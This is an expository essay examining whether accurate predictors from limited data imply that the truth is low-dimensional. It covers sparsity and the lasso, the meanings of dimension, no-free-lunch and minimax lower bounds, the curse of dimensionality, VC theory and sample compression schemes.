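# Why accurate predictive models imply low-dimensional structure, and how far the argument goes

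## The argument in outline and the meanings of "low-dimensional"

Statistical prediction means guessing an unobserved outcome, such as whether a patient will fall ill, from measured quantities. Its oldest standard tool, the method of least squares, dates to Gauss and Legendre in the early nineteenth century and works best when observations far outnumber the quantities measured on each. In genetics, imaging and finance, the measured quantities now often outnumber the observations. A laboratory can record millions of features of one person but may have only a few hundred people to study. Prediction often works even then. From this success, many statisticians and computer scientists argue that a predictor learned from limited data can be accurate only if the outcome can be described with few degrees of freedom, however many features are measured.

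Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 blood measurements from each of 100 people and notes each person's blood pressure a year later. An analyst builds a rule from these records and tries it on people who were not among the 100, and the guesses turn out close. A hundred records cannot pin down 10,000 separate effects. So blood pressure, the reasoning goes, cannot really depend on 10,000 separate things, and a handful of measurements (or a handful of combinations of them) must carry nearly all the information. In steps:

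1. Anyone who learns from examples has only finitely many of them.
2. Without restrictions, far too many functions fit those examples perfectly, and the functions disagree about new cases.
3. A method that still predicts new cases well must have worked under a restriction, which ruled out most of those functions or ranked them low.
4. The restriction must have matched the truth, since otherwise the predictions would have come out wrong.
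5. A restriction tight enough for so few examples leaves only a few degrees of freedom. So the truth has few degrees of freedom.

Only some of the steps in the list are theorems, though they read like one continuous deduction. The phrase "few degrees of freedom" also has at least five meanings.

### Predictors, fresh data and overfitting

A predictor is a rule that maps an input (here one person's 10,000 measurements) to a guess about an outcome. A person or an algorithm learns the rule by choosing it based on examples, called the training data. The number of examples is the sample size, n, and the number of variables in each input is the ambient dimension, D. Cases that played no part in the choice are fresh data. Only success on fresh data counts as prediction, because a lookup table of the 100 people's blood pressures makes no errors on those people but can't predict the next patient's.

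Even the best possible rule makes errors, because two people with identical measurements can have different blood pressures. Rigollet and Hütter (2023), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, split the average squared error of any predictor g into two parts:

$$\text{average of } (Y-g(X))^2 \;=\; \text{average of } (Y-f(X))^2 \;+\; \text{average of } (g(X)-f(X))^2$$

Here X is the input, Y is the outcome, and f(x) is the average outcome among everyone whose measurements equal x. In the five steps, "the truth" means f. The first term on the right is noise, which no predictor can remove. The second is the excess error, which comes from not knowing f.

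A predictor overfits when it reproduces the noise in the training data along with the pattern. Least squares can easily overfit. It predicts with a weighted sum of the measurements and picks the weights, or coefficients, that minimize the squared error on the training data. Hastie, Tibshirani and Wainwright (2015) point out in *Statistical Learning with Sparsity* that when D exceeds n, infinitely many sets of coefficients bring that error to zero, and such fits almost surely overfit. In general, a measurement that has a positive coefficient in one of these fits has a negative coefficient in another, so the fits disagree even on the direction of its effect.

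The analyst therefore has to use something besides the data. One option is to fix a hypothesis class, the set of predictors the method may choose from, such as all weighted sums. Another is to add a penalty that counts against some predictors in the class more than others. Both are forms of regularization. Two penalties are very common. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients, which shrinks all of them but sets none to zero. The lasso caps the sum of their absolute values, and a tight enough cap makes most coefficients exactly zero.

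The restriction in step 3 need not be deliberate. The fitting algorithm can steer towards some solutions and away from others even without an explicit penalty, an effect that *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) discusses as implicit regularization. Any tendency towards some predictors over others that fit equally well is called inductive bias.

### What each dimension costs

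Suppose the outcome really is a weighted sum of the D measurements plus noise of variance σ². The excess error of least squares, averaged over the training inputs, is then

$$\sigma^2 \, \frac{D}{n}$$

as long as D is no larger than n and no measurement duplicates the others. The reason is geometric. The noise in n outcomes spreads evenly over n perpendicular directions. The measurements span D of these directions, and along those D least squares cannot tell noise from signal, so it absorbs a share D/n of the noise. Ten measurements on 100 people cost a tenth of the noise variance and fifty cost half. At D = 100 the fit passes through every data point and has absorbed all the noise there is.

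The formula is no help past that point. Under some conditions on the inputs, Rigollet and Hütter prove a bound of the same form for fresh data, a constant times D/n. For the hospital that is about 100 times the noise variance, and guessing the average blood pressure for everybody would probably do better. They also prove that for *any* method, not just least squares, there is some linear function on which the excess error exceeds a constant times D/n. The proof relies on the fact that two sets of coefficients can be so close together (within about √(D/n) of each other, in units of the noise) that n observations are not enough to tell them apart reliably, and a method that is right about one will be wrong about the other.

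The picture changes if only k of the D coefficients differ from zero. An analyst who knew which k would pay about k/n. An analyst who does not know has to find them as well, and Rigollet and Hütter put the price of the search at the order of

$$\frac{k \log(eD/k)}{n}$$

With five relevant measurements out of 10,000 and 100 people, the estimation error is 0.05 times the noise variance if the analyst knows which five matter and, leaving constants aside, about 0.43 times if the analyst has to search for them. Both are far below the factor of 100 for an arbitrary relationship. The quantitative argument rests on this gap, because it shows that a relationship involving only a few measurements can be learned from far too little data to learn an arbitrary one, even when nobody knows beforehand which measurements matter.

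### The bet on sparsity

Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman turned this gap into practical advice, called "bet on sparsity", in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2001). They advise readers to "use a procedure that does well in sparse problems" because "no procedure does well in dense problems". A problem is sparse if only a few variables matter, and dense if very many matter a little each. Hastie and colleagues explain the bet in terms of information per parameter. The hospital has 100 people for 10,000 coefficients, or a hundredth of an observation per coefficient. If only five coefficients differ from zero, it has twenty observations for each of them.

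The textbook supports the rule with simulations that compare the lasso with ridge regression. *The Simulator* (2016), a paper on software for running such studies, repeats the comparison. The lasso beats ridge by a wide margin when few of the true coefficients are nonzero, but when many are, ridge wins only slightly and neither method predicts well.

Gelman, in *Contribution to the discussion of "Statistical exploration of the manifold hypothesis"*, compares the reasoning to Pascal's wager, which holds that a person should believe in God because the believer gains everything if God exists and loses little if not. Similarly, an analyst who uses the lasso gains a great deal if the truth is sparse and loses little if it is dense, because every other method would have failed too. Like Pascal's wager, the bet on sparsity gives a reason to act as though a belief were true, but no evidence that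 it is. The five-step argument goes further and infers from the sparse method's success that the truth was sparse, which the bet does not justify.

The wording of the losing case, where the truth is dense, has also changed over the years. In his 2014 essay "In praise of sparsity and convexity", Tibshirani restates it as a claim about recovery, that if the truth is dense, no method can recover the underlying model without a great deal of data per parameter. A passage from Hastie and co-authors, quoted in *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* (2019), is about prediction. It claims that if the truth is not sparse, "no method can do well, relative to the Bayes error", which is the error that remains for a predictor that knows f. The recovery claim is close to simple counting. The prediction claim is stronger, since a predictor can be close to f on average while getting most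 of the individual coefficients wrong. Gelman's objection, that a dense world has no discrete model to recover and so nothing is lost in failing to recover it, applies only to the recovery claim.

Theory for dense problems gives the bet on sparsity partial support. *Optimal Estimation and Prediction for Dense Signals in High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2012) notes that without a sparsity assumption, D/n often has to shrink towards zero for a method's error to vanish, while sparse problems may allow success even as D/n grows without limit. It also warns that sparse methods may be the wrong choice where the role of sparsity is unclear. Textbooks still favour the optimistic reading, and *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) presents sparse regression as what makes an ill-posed high-dimensional problem tractable.

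### Five meanings of "low-dimensional"

The bet on sparsity assumes that the outcome depends on few variables. Hastie and colleagues describe data on 349 cancer patients with 15 types of cancer and the activity of 4,718 genes. A lasso classifier gave nonzero weight to only 254 of the genes and misclassified about 10% of patients in cross-validation, which repeatedly sets some patients aside and tests on them. A standard support vector classifier that used every gene had an error of 13%. The theory does not require exact zeros, and *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* observes that it is often enough for most variables to contribute very little. Sparsity also depends on the choice of variables. Almost no pixels in a photograph are zero, but a wavelet transform rewrites the picture as a sum of localized waves. Candès and Wakin kept only the largest 25,000 wavelet coefficients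 of a megapixel image, or 2.5% of them, with almost no visible loss.

Whether data have a small intrinsic dimension depends only on the inputs, whatever the outcome being predicted. For example, when a scan of a handwritten 3, stored as 256 pixel values, is rotated slightly, nearly all the pixel values along the edges of the stroke change. But the angle alone is enough to identify each rotated image, so the images form a one-dimensional curve in a 256-dimensional space. The manifold hypothesis is that real data generally lie near such curves and surfaces, and it does not require any variable to be irrelevant.

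Effective dimension is the number of directions in the data that a fitting method can use at a given strength of regularization. In kernel methods, which fit functions by comparing examples pair by pair, Hastie and Zhu show that the penalty falls most heavily on directions with small eigenvalues, where the data vary little. For ridge regression, the usual count is the sum, over all directions, of v/(v + λ), where v is the variation of the data in that direction and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the data vary by 100 in each of ten directions and by 0.001 in each of 990 others. The count is about 11 with λ = 1 and about 505 with λ = 0.001. The data are the same in both cases, so effective dimension depends on the method as well as the data and cannot by itself be a fact about the world.

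The fourth meaning is that the set of candidate models, called the class, is small. If the hospital considers only rules of the form "predict high blood pressure if measurement number j is above average", it has 10,000 candidates, one for each measurement. By comparison, there are 2 to the power 1,024 yes-or-no functions of just ten yes-or-no measurements. Researchers also gauge the size of a class by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A small class can have complicated members. If the only candidates are two particular neural networks with a billion weights each, a few dozen examples are usually enough to identify the better one, provided their accuracy differs much.

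Finally, low-dimensional can mean that the true function has a short description, measured in bits under a code fixed in advance. The code must be fixed first because anyone could later devise one that describes a chosen function in a single bit. The rule "high if an odd number of the 10,000 measurements are above average" fits on one line, yet it depends on every measurement, and the inputs can be arbitrarily spread out. Short descriptions are closely related to small classes, because picking one member out of M takes log₂ M bits. For example, there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose five measurements out of 10,000, so specifying the choice takes about 60 bits. The logarithm in the formula for k relevant variables comes from the bits needed to specify which variables are relevant.

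These meanings come apart in both directions, so evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for another.

### Two kinds of parsimony

Dubova and colleagues make a related distinction between two kinds of parsimony, or simplicity, in scientific models. A model is parsimonious by constraints when it can fit only a narrow range of possible data. In their example of an untested drug, the model "the drug has no effect" allows one outcome, while "the drug has some effect, in either direction and of any size" allows nearly all of them. A model is parsimonious by components when it has few meaningful parts, such as causes, variables or rules. Chomsky's universal grammar is an example, because it derives the variety of human languages from a small set of rules, where a rival theory might list separate rules for each language.

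Parsimony by components and parsimony by constraints often go together. Each variable added to a regression is another component, and its adjustable coefficient lets the model fit more patterns. But a model with many components can still be tightly constrained if they leave nothing to adjust. Quantum electrodynamics has many theoretical parts and makes extremely precise predictions, so it is complex by components and parsimonious by constraints. A model can also have few components and weak constraints. Dubova and colleagues mention a nonlinear model whose single parameter lets it reproduce anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant.

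Learning theory is almost entirely about constraints. The number of examples a method needs depends on how many different patterns its predictors can fit, and the number of parts in the model matters only insofar as it changes that. People who want to understand a phenomenon usually care about components. Someone who infers from an accurate predictor that there must be a few underlying causes is drawing a conclusion about components from a premise about constraints, and quantum electrodynamics shows that this inference can fail.

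### Which steps are theorems

The number of examples is obviously finite. Unrestricted functions can fit them in infinitely many ways, which is a theorem that is elementary in the linear case.

The claim that success requires a restriction (step 3) is a theorem only about the worst case. The lower bound of order D/n means that for every method there is some linear function on which it does badly, but this need not be the function the hospital faces. For example, a rule that guesses a pressure of 120 for everyone, without looking at any data, does very well in a town where everyone's pressure is close to 120. A single success can be luck, or can reflect a restriction that came from somewhere other than the 100 examples.

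Step 4, that the restriction matched the truth, follows from splitting the error into noise and excess. If the excess error is small, the predictor is close to f, so f is close to something the method could produce. This closeness is an average over the kinds of input that occur, and the two may differ on other kinds. The excess error must also be small in absolute terms, not just smaller than a rival's. In the cancer example, nobody knows how much of the 10% error was unavoidable, or therefore how close the 254-gene classifier came to f.

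The last step is an inference with at least two gaps. First, the theorems show that no method can learn *every* member of a rich class from few examples, but a particular member may still be easy to learn with a method whose bias suits it. Second, an accurate predictor can be simple in a way that the truth is not. *Bad estimation, good prediction* (2025) examines cases where the lasso predicts well although the true coefficients are dense, as they are when a few hidden factors drive the outcome and also affect thousands of measurements. The lasso selects a few measurements that stand in for the factors. If the measurements are of genes, its short list of "important" genes is misleading, which matters if somebody treats those genes as drug targets. The example refutes the inference to few variables but not the broader inference to low-dimensional structure, because the truth here still has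 few hidden factors. According to the paper, the lasso is not expected to be appropriate when the number of hidden components is large.

Dubova and colleagues hold that complex models are sometimes essential to scientific progress, and they note that a preference for simple models can result from having little data. By contrast, a reader commenting on Gelman's 2013 blog post about the bet on sparsity argued that even useful approximations could not exist in a truly dense world, so a useful model is itself a sign of some sparsity in the world. Gelman replied that in the problems he works on, no coefficient is exactly zero and no gap separates a few large effects from many tiny ones. He uses sparse models anyway, for reasons unrelated to whether reality is sparse.

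## Why functions without structure cannot be learned from finite samples

The five-step argument depends on the claim that learning from limited data requires some restriction on what might be learned. Several theorems support this claim. One assumes nothing about the outcome, and others assume that it varies smoothly or even linearly with the input variables. In all of them, the number of examples needed grows with the number of variables, often extremely fast.

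### The no-free-lunch theorem

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. Someone wants to predict whether a bowl will be tasty from three yes-or-no features: whether it is hot, whether its colour is bright and whether it smells. There are eight possible kinds of bowl, and so 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them as tasty or not. If the person has tried six kinds, four labelings of the other two are consistent with the results so far. Whatever the person predicts for those two, one labeling makes both predictions right, one makes both wrong, and two make one right and one wrong. The average error over the four labelings is 1/2, the same as for a coin toss. This holds for every method and every set of six observed labels.

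A short proof in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) assigns each input's correct label by a fair coin flip. The training labels then carry no information about the other labels, so any predictor is wrong on average half the time on inputs outside the training data. If the training data cover at most half of the inputs, the average error over all inputs is at least 1/4. Some labeling must therefore give an error of 1/4 or more, even though another predictor would make no errors on it. Wolpert and Schaffer proved general versions of this result in the 1990s. Covering half of the inputs soon becomes impossible as the number of measurements grows, since ten yes-or-no measurements allow 1,024 different inputs and 10,000 allow about 10^3010.

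Averaging over all labelings is controversial because it gives patternless labelings as much weight as sensible ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald recount the objection that this amounts to assuming a universe in which learning is impossible. Wolpert replied that nobody can rule out such a universe in advance, so anyone who trusts an algorithm has to justify some other weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden lies with Wolpert, who gave no good reason for equal weights or for putting probabilities on possible worlds at all. They accept a weaker claim that needs no averaging, which is that every method that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another method does well.

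That weaker statement is enough for the five-step argument. It implies that every such method has an inductive bias, and that the bias must suit the problem. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses this mathematically. An algorithm's performance on new inputs depends on a sum over all possible target functions, and the sum is large when the functions the algorithm favours, given the training data, are also the probable ones.

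Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that a preference for labelings with short descriptions could serve as the single bias in every interesting domain. They are probably right that most problems people care about are compressible in this sense, but compressibility is a severe restriction. Listing the labels of 1,024 inputs takes 1,024 bits, and no code can shorten more than one in a thousand of these labelings by more than ten bits.

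### Smooth functions and the curse of dimensionality

In the oatmeal example, knowing about one bowl gives no information about a similar one. Real outcomes are seldom like that, and two patients with almost the same measurements usually have similar blood pressure. Statisticians express this as smoothness, s, which is roughly the number of bounded derivatives of the true function f. Smoothness makes learning possible in principle. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, worked out how fast it can go. In terms of squared error, the best rate for functions of D variables is

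$$n^{-2s/(2s+D)}$$

This is a minimax rate, meaning that some method achieves it, up to a constant, for every function in the class, and no method can achieve a faster rate for all of them.

The lower bound comes from a construction with bumps. Scale each variable to run from 0 to 1, and cut the resulting cube into small cubes of side 1/m, of which there are m^D. In each small cube, f either has a bump or is flat. A bump that has to rise and fall within a width of 1/m, with its s-th derivative bounded, can be no taller than about m^(-s). The analyst has to detect this small height through noise. With noise of variance 1, an average over j observations is uncertain by about 1/√j, so detecting one bump takes about m^(2s) observations in its cube. Covering all the cubes takes

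$$n \approx m^{2s}\cdot m^{D} = m^{2s+D}$$

With fewer examples, any method will be wrong about a sizeable share of the cubes, and each mistake adds a squared error of about m^(-2s) in its cube. Solving for m in terms of n and substituting it into this error gives Stone's rate.

*Black-Box Assisted Regression* (2026) and *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) both make proofs of this kind rigorous with Fano's inequality, which gives a lower limit on how often someone will pick the wrong candidate when the data carry too few bits to identify the right one. *Minimax-optimal nonparametric regression in high dimensions* (2014) counts the candidates. Out of M cubes one can choose at least 2^(M/8) patterns of bumps such that any two differ in at least M/8 cubes, so the number of smooth functions at least ε apart grows like the exponential of (1/ε)^(D/s). With 20 variables, s = 2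 and ε = 0.1, that is the exponential of 10¹⁰, and identifying one function among so many takes about 10¹⁰ bits. Each noisy example supplies only about ε², or 0.01, of a bit about such small differences, so the analyst needs about 10¹² examples.

The rate leads to the same figure. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) sets the rate equal to a target squared error δ and solves for n, which gives n of order δ^(-(2s+D)/(2s)). The table uses s = 2 and sets all constants to 1.

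| Variables (D) | Examples for a squared error of 0.01 | Factor by which n must grow to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10³ | 2.8 |
| 20 | 10¹² | 64 |
| 200 | 10¹⁰² | about 2 × 10¹⁵ |

This growth is called the curse of dimensionality, a phrase Richard Bellman coined in his work on dynamic programming. In the hospital example, with 10,000 measurements, 100 patients and the same smoothness, the formula gives an error of 0.998, so the data are practically useless. To keep the error the same, smoothness must grow in proportion to the number of variables, because the exponent depends only on the ratio of D to s. A function of 200 variables needs 200 bounded derivatives to be as easy to learn as a function of two variables with two bounded derivatives.

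The constants also depend on D. *The sample complexity of level set approximation* (2020) uses bumps to bound the number of examples needed for a related task, finding where a function takes a given value. The bound's leading constant shrinks rapidly with dimension. For functions of 20 variables that change by at most 1 per unit of distance, it is around 10⁻⁴⁸, and a differently shaped bump raises it only to about 10⁻¹⁸. Such factors can cancel much of the growth at moderate accuracy, so the table is a guide to how the number of examples needed grows, not to the number itself.

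A better method doesn't remove the curse of dimensionality. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) shows that, even without noise or sampling, a method with N adjustable parameters that must approximate every function of D variables with r bounded derivatives has a worst-case error of order N^(-r/D) at best. With twenty variables and two derivatives, an error of 0.1 requires about 10¹⁰ parameters, even if the function is fully known. The only ways to avoid this are to consider a different class of functions or to assume additional structure. For example, if the inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface, the rate depends on the dimension of that surface instead of D.

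### Linear rules with more variables than examples

A linear function has only D coefficients, and when D is no larger than n, the worst-case error is at least σ²D/n. When D exceeds n, the worst-case error is infinite, even without noise. Data from 100 patients give information about at most 100 of the 10,000 directions in the space of measurements, and nothing limits how strongly the outcome depends on the other 9,900. Ayme and Loureiro (2025) start from this problem in *Breaking the curse of dimensionality for linear rules*.

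Infinite error is an artefact of allowing infinitely strong effects. Ayme and Loureiro therefore fix the explained variance ρ², which is the part of the outcome's variation that the measurements account for. They consider methods whose predictions are weighted sums of the training outcomes, with weights that depend only on the inputs. Ridge regression and kernel methods fit this description, as does gradient descent on a linear model starting from zero. The lasso does not, since the outcomes influence which variables it keeps. Now rescale the inputs so that they vary equally in every direction, and average over true relationships that point in all directions equally often. Under a symmetry condition on the inputs, the best such method has an error of at least

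$$\rho^2\left(1-\frac{n+2}{D}\right)$$

even when there is no noise. For the hospital this is 99% of ρ², and ρ² is the error from ignoring the measurements and predicting the average for everyone. The reason is simple enough: the 100 patients capture about a hundredth of a relationship that is spread evenly over 10,000 directions.

Escaping this limit requires the outcome to depend mainly on the directions in which the data vary most. Ayme and Loureiro assign each direction a strength that combines how much the data vary along it with how much the outcome depends on it, and show that the noiseless error is at least the total strength outside the n strongest directions. If the strengths halved from each direction to the next, the remainder after 100 directions would be 2^(-100) of the total, and 100 patients would be plenty. They also show that noise adds an error of the familiar form, with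 an effective dimension in place of D.

The method must also be able to exploit the structure. Most of these linear rules give the same predictions when every input is rotated. If the measurements are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, such a rule has the same error for every true relationship of a given strength, because a rotation can turn any such relationship into any other. The 99% figure then applies even if blood pressure depends on only one measurement, a case the lasso handles easily.

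### Two groups of patients in many dimensions

*An Impossibility Result for High Dimensional Supervised Learning* (Rohban, Ishwar and colleagues, 2013) proves a lower bound for one of the most ordinary problems in statistics. Such bounds are therefore not limited to bumps in a cube, which a critic could call an artificial worst case. The task is to tell apart two equally common classes, such as patients with and without a stroke. The measurements of each class follow a normal distribution with independent noise of standard deviation β in every coordinate. The class averages are h and −h, where h is an unknown vector of length 1. The learner knows everything about the two distributions except h.

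Someone who knew h would check which side a new patient falls on. With β = 0.5, this gives an error of 2.3%, however many measurements there are. Rohban and colleagues keep this unavoidable error constant while D grows faster than n, and prove that the worst-case error of any method approaches at least 50%.

In the proof, h is equally likely to point in any direction. The best the learner can do is to flip the sign of every example from the second class, average all the examples, and use that average as an estimate of h. The estimate equals h plus noise. Each coordinate of the noise is tiny, with variance β²/n, but there are D coordinates, so the squared length of the noise is about β²D/n. Once D/n is large, the noise is much longer than h and the estimate points almost at right angles to the true direction. The resulting error is approximately

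$$Q\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{1+\beta^2 D/n}}\right)$$

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. For 100 patients and β = 0.5, this comes to 3.7% with 100 measurements, 35% with 10,000 and 48% with a million. The classes are just as distinct in each case, and the added measurements have made the right direction harder to find.

Partial knowledge of h often doesn't help. Rohban and colleagues show that if the possible directions make up any fixed fraction of the whole sphere as D grows, the learner still does no better than chance in the limit. For example, knowing the signs of ten coordinates of h leaves about a thousandth of the sphere, which is still a fixed fraction. To allow better than chance, the fraction must shrink to zero, but this is far from sufficient. Knowing that one coordinate is exactly zero also reduces the fraction to zero, yet leaves the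 problem essentially unchanged. Sparsity is sufficient if the sizes of the coordinates, sorted from largest to smallest, fall off fast enough. The learner can then shrink the estimated coordinates and set the small ones to zero, and its error approaches that of someone who knows h, even when D is vastly larger than n.

Rohban and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge is necessary in such problems. They prove this for normal distributions and two classes and expect it to hold more widely, although their proof may not extend to other cases.

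### What unlimited data would change

These results all concern finite samples, and the need for structure disappears as the number of examples n grows without limit. *Consistent Nonparametric Regression* (Stone, 1977) proved that some methods approach the best possible predictor for every distribution of inputs and outcomes, a property called universal consistency. One such method is k-nearest neighbours, which predicts the average outcome among the k training examples closest to the new input. It works if k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero, and the outcome has a finite average size. *On the Strong Universal Consistency of Nearest Neighbor Regression Function Estimates* (Devroye, Gyorfi and colleagues, 1994) showed that for bounded outcomes, convergence in probability implies convergence with probability one. If k also grows faster than log n, nearest neighbours converge with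 probability one even when the outcome is unbounded.

So if data were unlimited, accurate prediction would be no evidence that f is simple, because nearest neighbours would eventually succeed for any f. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data this takes. Suppose a million inputs are spread evenly over a cube. A smaller cube containing 100 of them has sides 1% as long with two variables, 63% as long with 20, and 95% as long with 200. With many variables, even the nearest neighbours are far away, and their average outcome is close to the overall average.

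Devroye (1982) proved in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error* that no classification rule can guarantee, for every distribution, how fast its error approaches the lowest possible error. For any rule and any sequence of positive numbers that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a single distribution for which the rule's error exceeds the lowest possible error by more than the nth number in the sequence, for infinitely many sample sizes n. The sequence could be 1/ln(ln n), which is still about 0.18 when n is 10¹⁰⁰.

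Von Luxburg and Schölkopf, in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), cite a theorem that for every sample size n and every classifier, there is a noise-free problem on which the classifier's expected error is arbitrarily close to 1/2. This is compatible with universal consistency because consistency concerns a fixed problem as n grows, whereas here the problem is chosen after n. They give the example of a finite set of inputs. A lookup table works perfectly once the sample contains every input, but a learner who doesn't know how many inputs there are cannot tell how close the sample is to that point.

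### The worst case and the case at hand

Most of these results, like the D/n bound for linear functions, describe the worst case over a class, and the hard member may be different at each sample size n. Antos and Lugosi criticize such bounds because they don't show how the error falls for a single fixed problem as data accumulate. The worst-case error over a class can stay large at every n while the error on each member falls exponentially fast, even when the class has infinite VC dimension.

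A learner can write down an endless list of candidate rules in advance and always use the first one that agrees with all the data so far. If the truth is rule number 500 and there is no noise, only 499 rules come before it. Each of those that is wrong a fraction e of the time survives n examples with probability (1 − e)^n, which soon becomes negligible. But no sample size suffices for every rule on the list, since the truth might be rule number 10¹⁰⁰. The order of the list is an inductive bias that takes the place of restricting the learner to a small class of rules.

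This complaint does not apply to Devroye's slow-rate theorem, as Devroye and Lugosi (1995) note, because the theorem's bad distribution stays the same for all n. That distribution still depends on the rule, however, and a different rule might do well on it. None of the theorems can identify a particular function that every method must fail on, because a method that always guesses that function would succeed.

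### What remains possible under weak assumptions

In *Low Assumptions, High Dimensions*, Wasserman (2011) surveys the guarantees statisticians can make without strong assumptions and finds that they quickly become fewer as the dimension rises. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that, even with a single variable, no informative confidence interval for the mean can be valid for every distribution, because a very rare, very large value could shift the mean without appearing in the sample. Some one-sided statements are still possible, such as a lower bound on the number of peaks in a distribution, but with two variables even that bound is impossible.

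Prediction fares better, provided the guarantee is relative. Wasserman describes a setting with no probability in it at all, in which a forecaster has access to N experts and must predict a sequence of yes-or-no events one at a time. By weighting the experts according to their past record, the forecaster can keep the average error within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2n}}$$

of the best expert's after n rounds, whatever the sequence turns out to be. With 10,000 experts and 1,000 rounds the gap is at most 0.07. If all the experts are bad, so is the forecaster.

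Greenshtein and Ritov proved a corresponding result for the lasso in 2004 that doesn't require the true relationship to be linear or sparse. Under very weak conditions, the lasso's error exceeds that of the best linear predictor whose coefficients have a total size of at most L by no more than the order of L²√(log D/n). Increasing the number of measurements D from 10,000 to a million raises this bound by only about a fifth. The curse of dimensionality largely disappears here only because the lasso is compared with a restricted set of predictors, and the bound doesn't show whether any predictor in that set is good.

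Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend standard learning methods on similar grounds. They treat such a method as taking two inputs, the data and a model that the analyst chooses, and ask only that it perform as well as possible relative to that model. This justifies minimizing training error rather than maximizing it, although the original no-free-lunch theorem seemed to imply that the two were equally good. The analyst must still use knowledge of the problem to choose the model.

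When data have far more variables than examples, Wasserman recommends fitting a sparse linear predictor, assuming that the linear model is wrong, and not trying to interpret the coefficients. He finds it inconceivable that the true relationship between a disease and the activity of 50,000 genes is linear, but he has no doubt that the lasso is useful anyway.

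## What successful learning proves about the thing learned

The lower bounds show that learning needs some restriction, but not that the truth behind an accurate predictor is simple. The closest results to that stronger claim are for yes/no predictions, where learning theorists have proved that a problem is learnable exactly when it is simple in a certain sense.

### The VC theorem

Leslie Valiant proposed the standard framework for learnability in 1984. In its statistical form, a class of yes/no predictors is learnable if some method, given enough examples, finds a predictor with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The method must succeed whichever predictor in the class is the true one and however the inputs are distributed. The number of examples may depend only on the class, ε and δ.

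The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) theorem states that a class is learnable in this sense exactly when its VC dimension, V, is finite. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017), in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*, call this remarkable because the answer to a question about arbitrary distributions and arbitrarily complicated learning methods depends only on how a class labels finite sets of points.

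The rule "high if measurement 7 is above t", with t adjustable, has a VC dimension of V = 1, since no t makes the smaller of two values high and the larger one low. Rules defined by an upright rectangle on a plot of two variables have V = 4. Weighted sums of D measurements with a cutoff have V = D + 1, or 10,001 for the hospital. V often equals the number of adjustable numbers, but the rule "high if sin(ax) is positive" has only one, a, and its V is infinite, because for any labeling of suitably spaced points, some value of a produces it.

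For a fixed δ, a learner needs on the order of V/ε examples if the truth belongs to the class, as Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*. If outcomes are noisy or the truth lies outside the class, the learner can only aim for an error within ε of the best member's, and the number of examples rises to the order of V/ε². With V = 10 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 examples in the first case and 100,000 in the second.

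The coin-flip argument from the no-free-lunch theorem explains why a class with large V needs many examples. Suppose the class can label some V points in every possible way. Let one of them be very common, and let the other V − 1 share a total probability of 8ε equally. A learner with fewer than (V − 1)/(16ε) examples will on average have seen at most half of the rare points. On the rest it does no better than a coin toss, so its average error is at least 8ε × ½ × ½ = 2ε. If V is infinite, the same construction shows that no fixed number of examples is enough.

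A finite V is enough because it limits how many labelings the class can produce. With V = 3, a class can label 100 points in at most 166,751 of the about 10³⁰ possible ways. On any sample, the class therefore behaves like a fairly short list of candidates, which makes it unlikely that any bad candidate fits the data by luck.

### Rebuilding a rule from a few examples

The theorem links learnability to a number that does not obviously measure simplicity in any ordinary sense. In 1986, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth suggested a more intuitive measure, the number of examples needed to recover the labels of all the others in the sample. Suppose the true rule labels points inside an upright rectangle positive and points outside it negative. The smallest upright rectangle around the positive examples fits the whole sample, and at most four examples determine it, one for each side. Someone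 given only those four can rebuild this rectangle and recover every other label in the sample.

A procedure like this is a sample compression scheme. A compressor picks a few examples from the sample, possibly adding a few extra bits. A reconstructor, which can depend on the class but not on the rest of the sample, turns this message into a rule that must agree with every example in the sample. The number of examples sent must stay below a fixed limit, however large the sample is.

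Compression guarantees accurate prediction with high probability. Suppose a sample of 1,000 examples can be reduced to at most four, from which we can rebuild a rule that labels the whole sample correctly. For any given four, the rebuilt rule doesn't depend on the other 996, so those serve as a fresh test. A rule with an error above ε passes that test with a probability of at most (1 − ε)⁹⁹⁶. There are about 4.2 × 10¹⁰ ways to choose up to four examples out of 1,000, and multiplying the two numbers bounds the probability that any such rule passes. Setting that bound to 5% shows, with 95% confidence, that the error is below 2.8%. Moran, Shpilka and colleagues (2015) present this as a provably useful form of Occam's razor in *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension*.

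Littlestone and Warmuth also asked whether, conversely, every learnable class has a compression scheme of bounded size. Early schemes needed a number of examples that grew with the logarithm of the sample size. Thirty years after the question was posed, Moran and Yehudayoff proved in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2015) that a number depending only on V is always enough, though their bound is exponential in V. Sally Floyd and Warmuth had conjectured in 1995 that a number proportional to V is enough, and this is still unsettled. In November 2026, Cai and colleagues proved that on the order of V² log² V examples are enough. An AI system running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof, at a cost of about $344, and the researchers then simplified it. For V = 100, leaving constants aside, the exponential bound is about 10³⁰ examples, the new bound is about 440,000, and the conjectured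 bound is 100.

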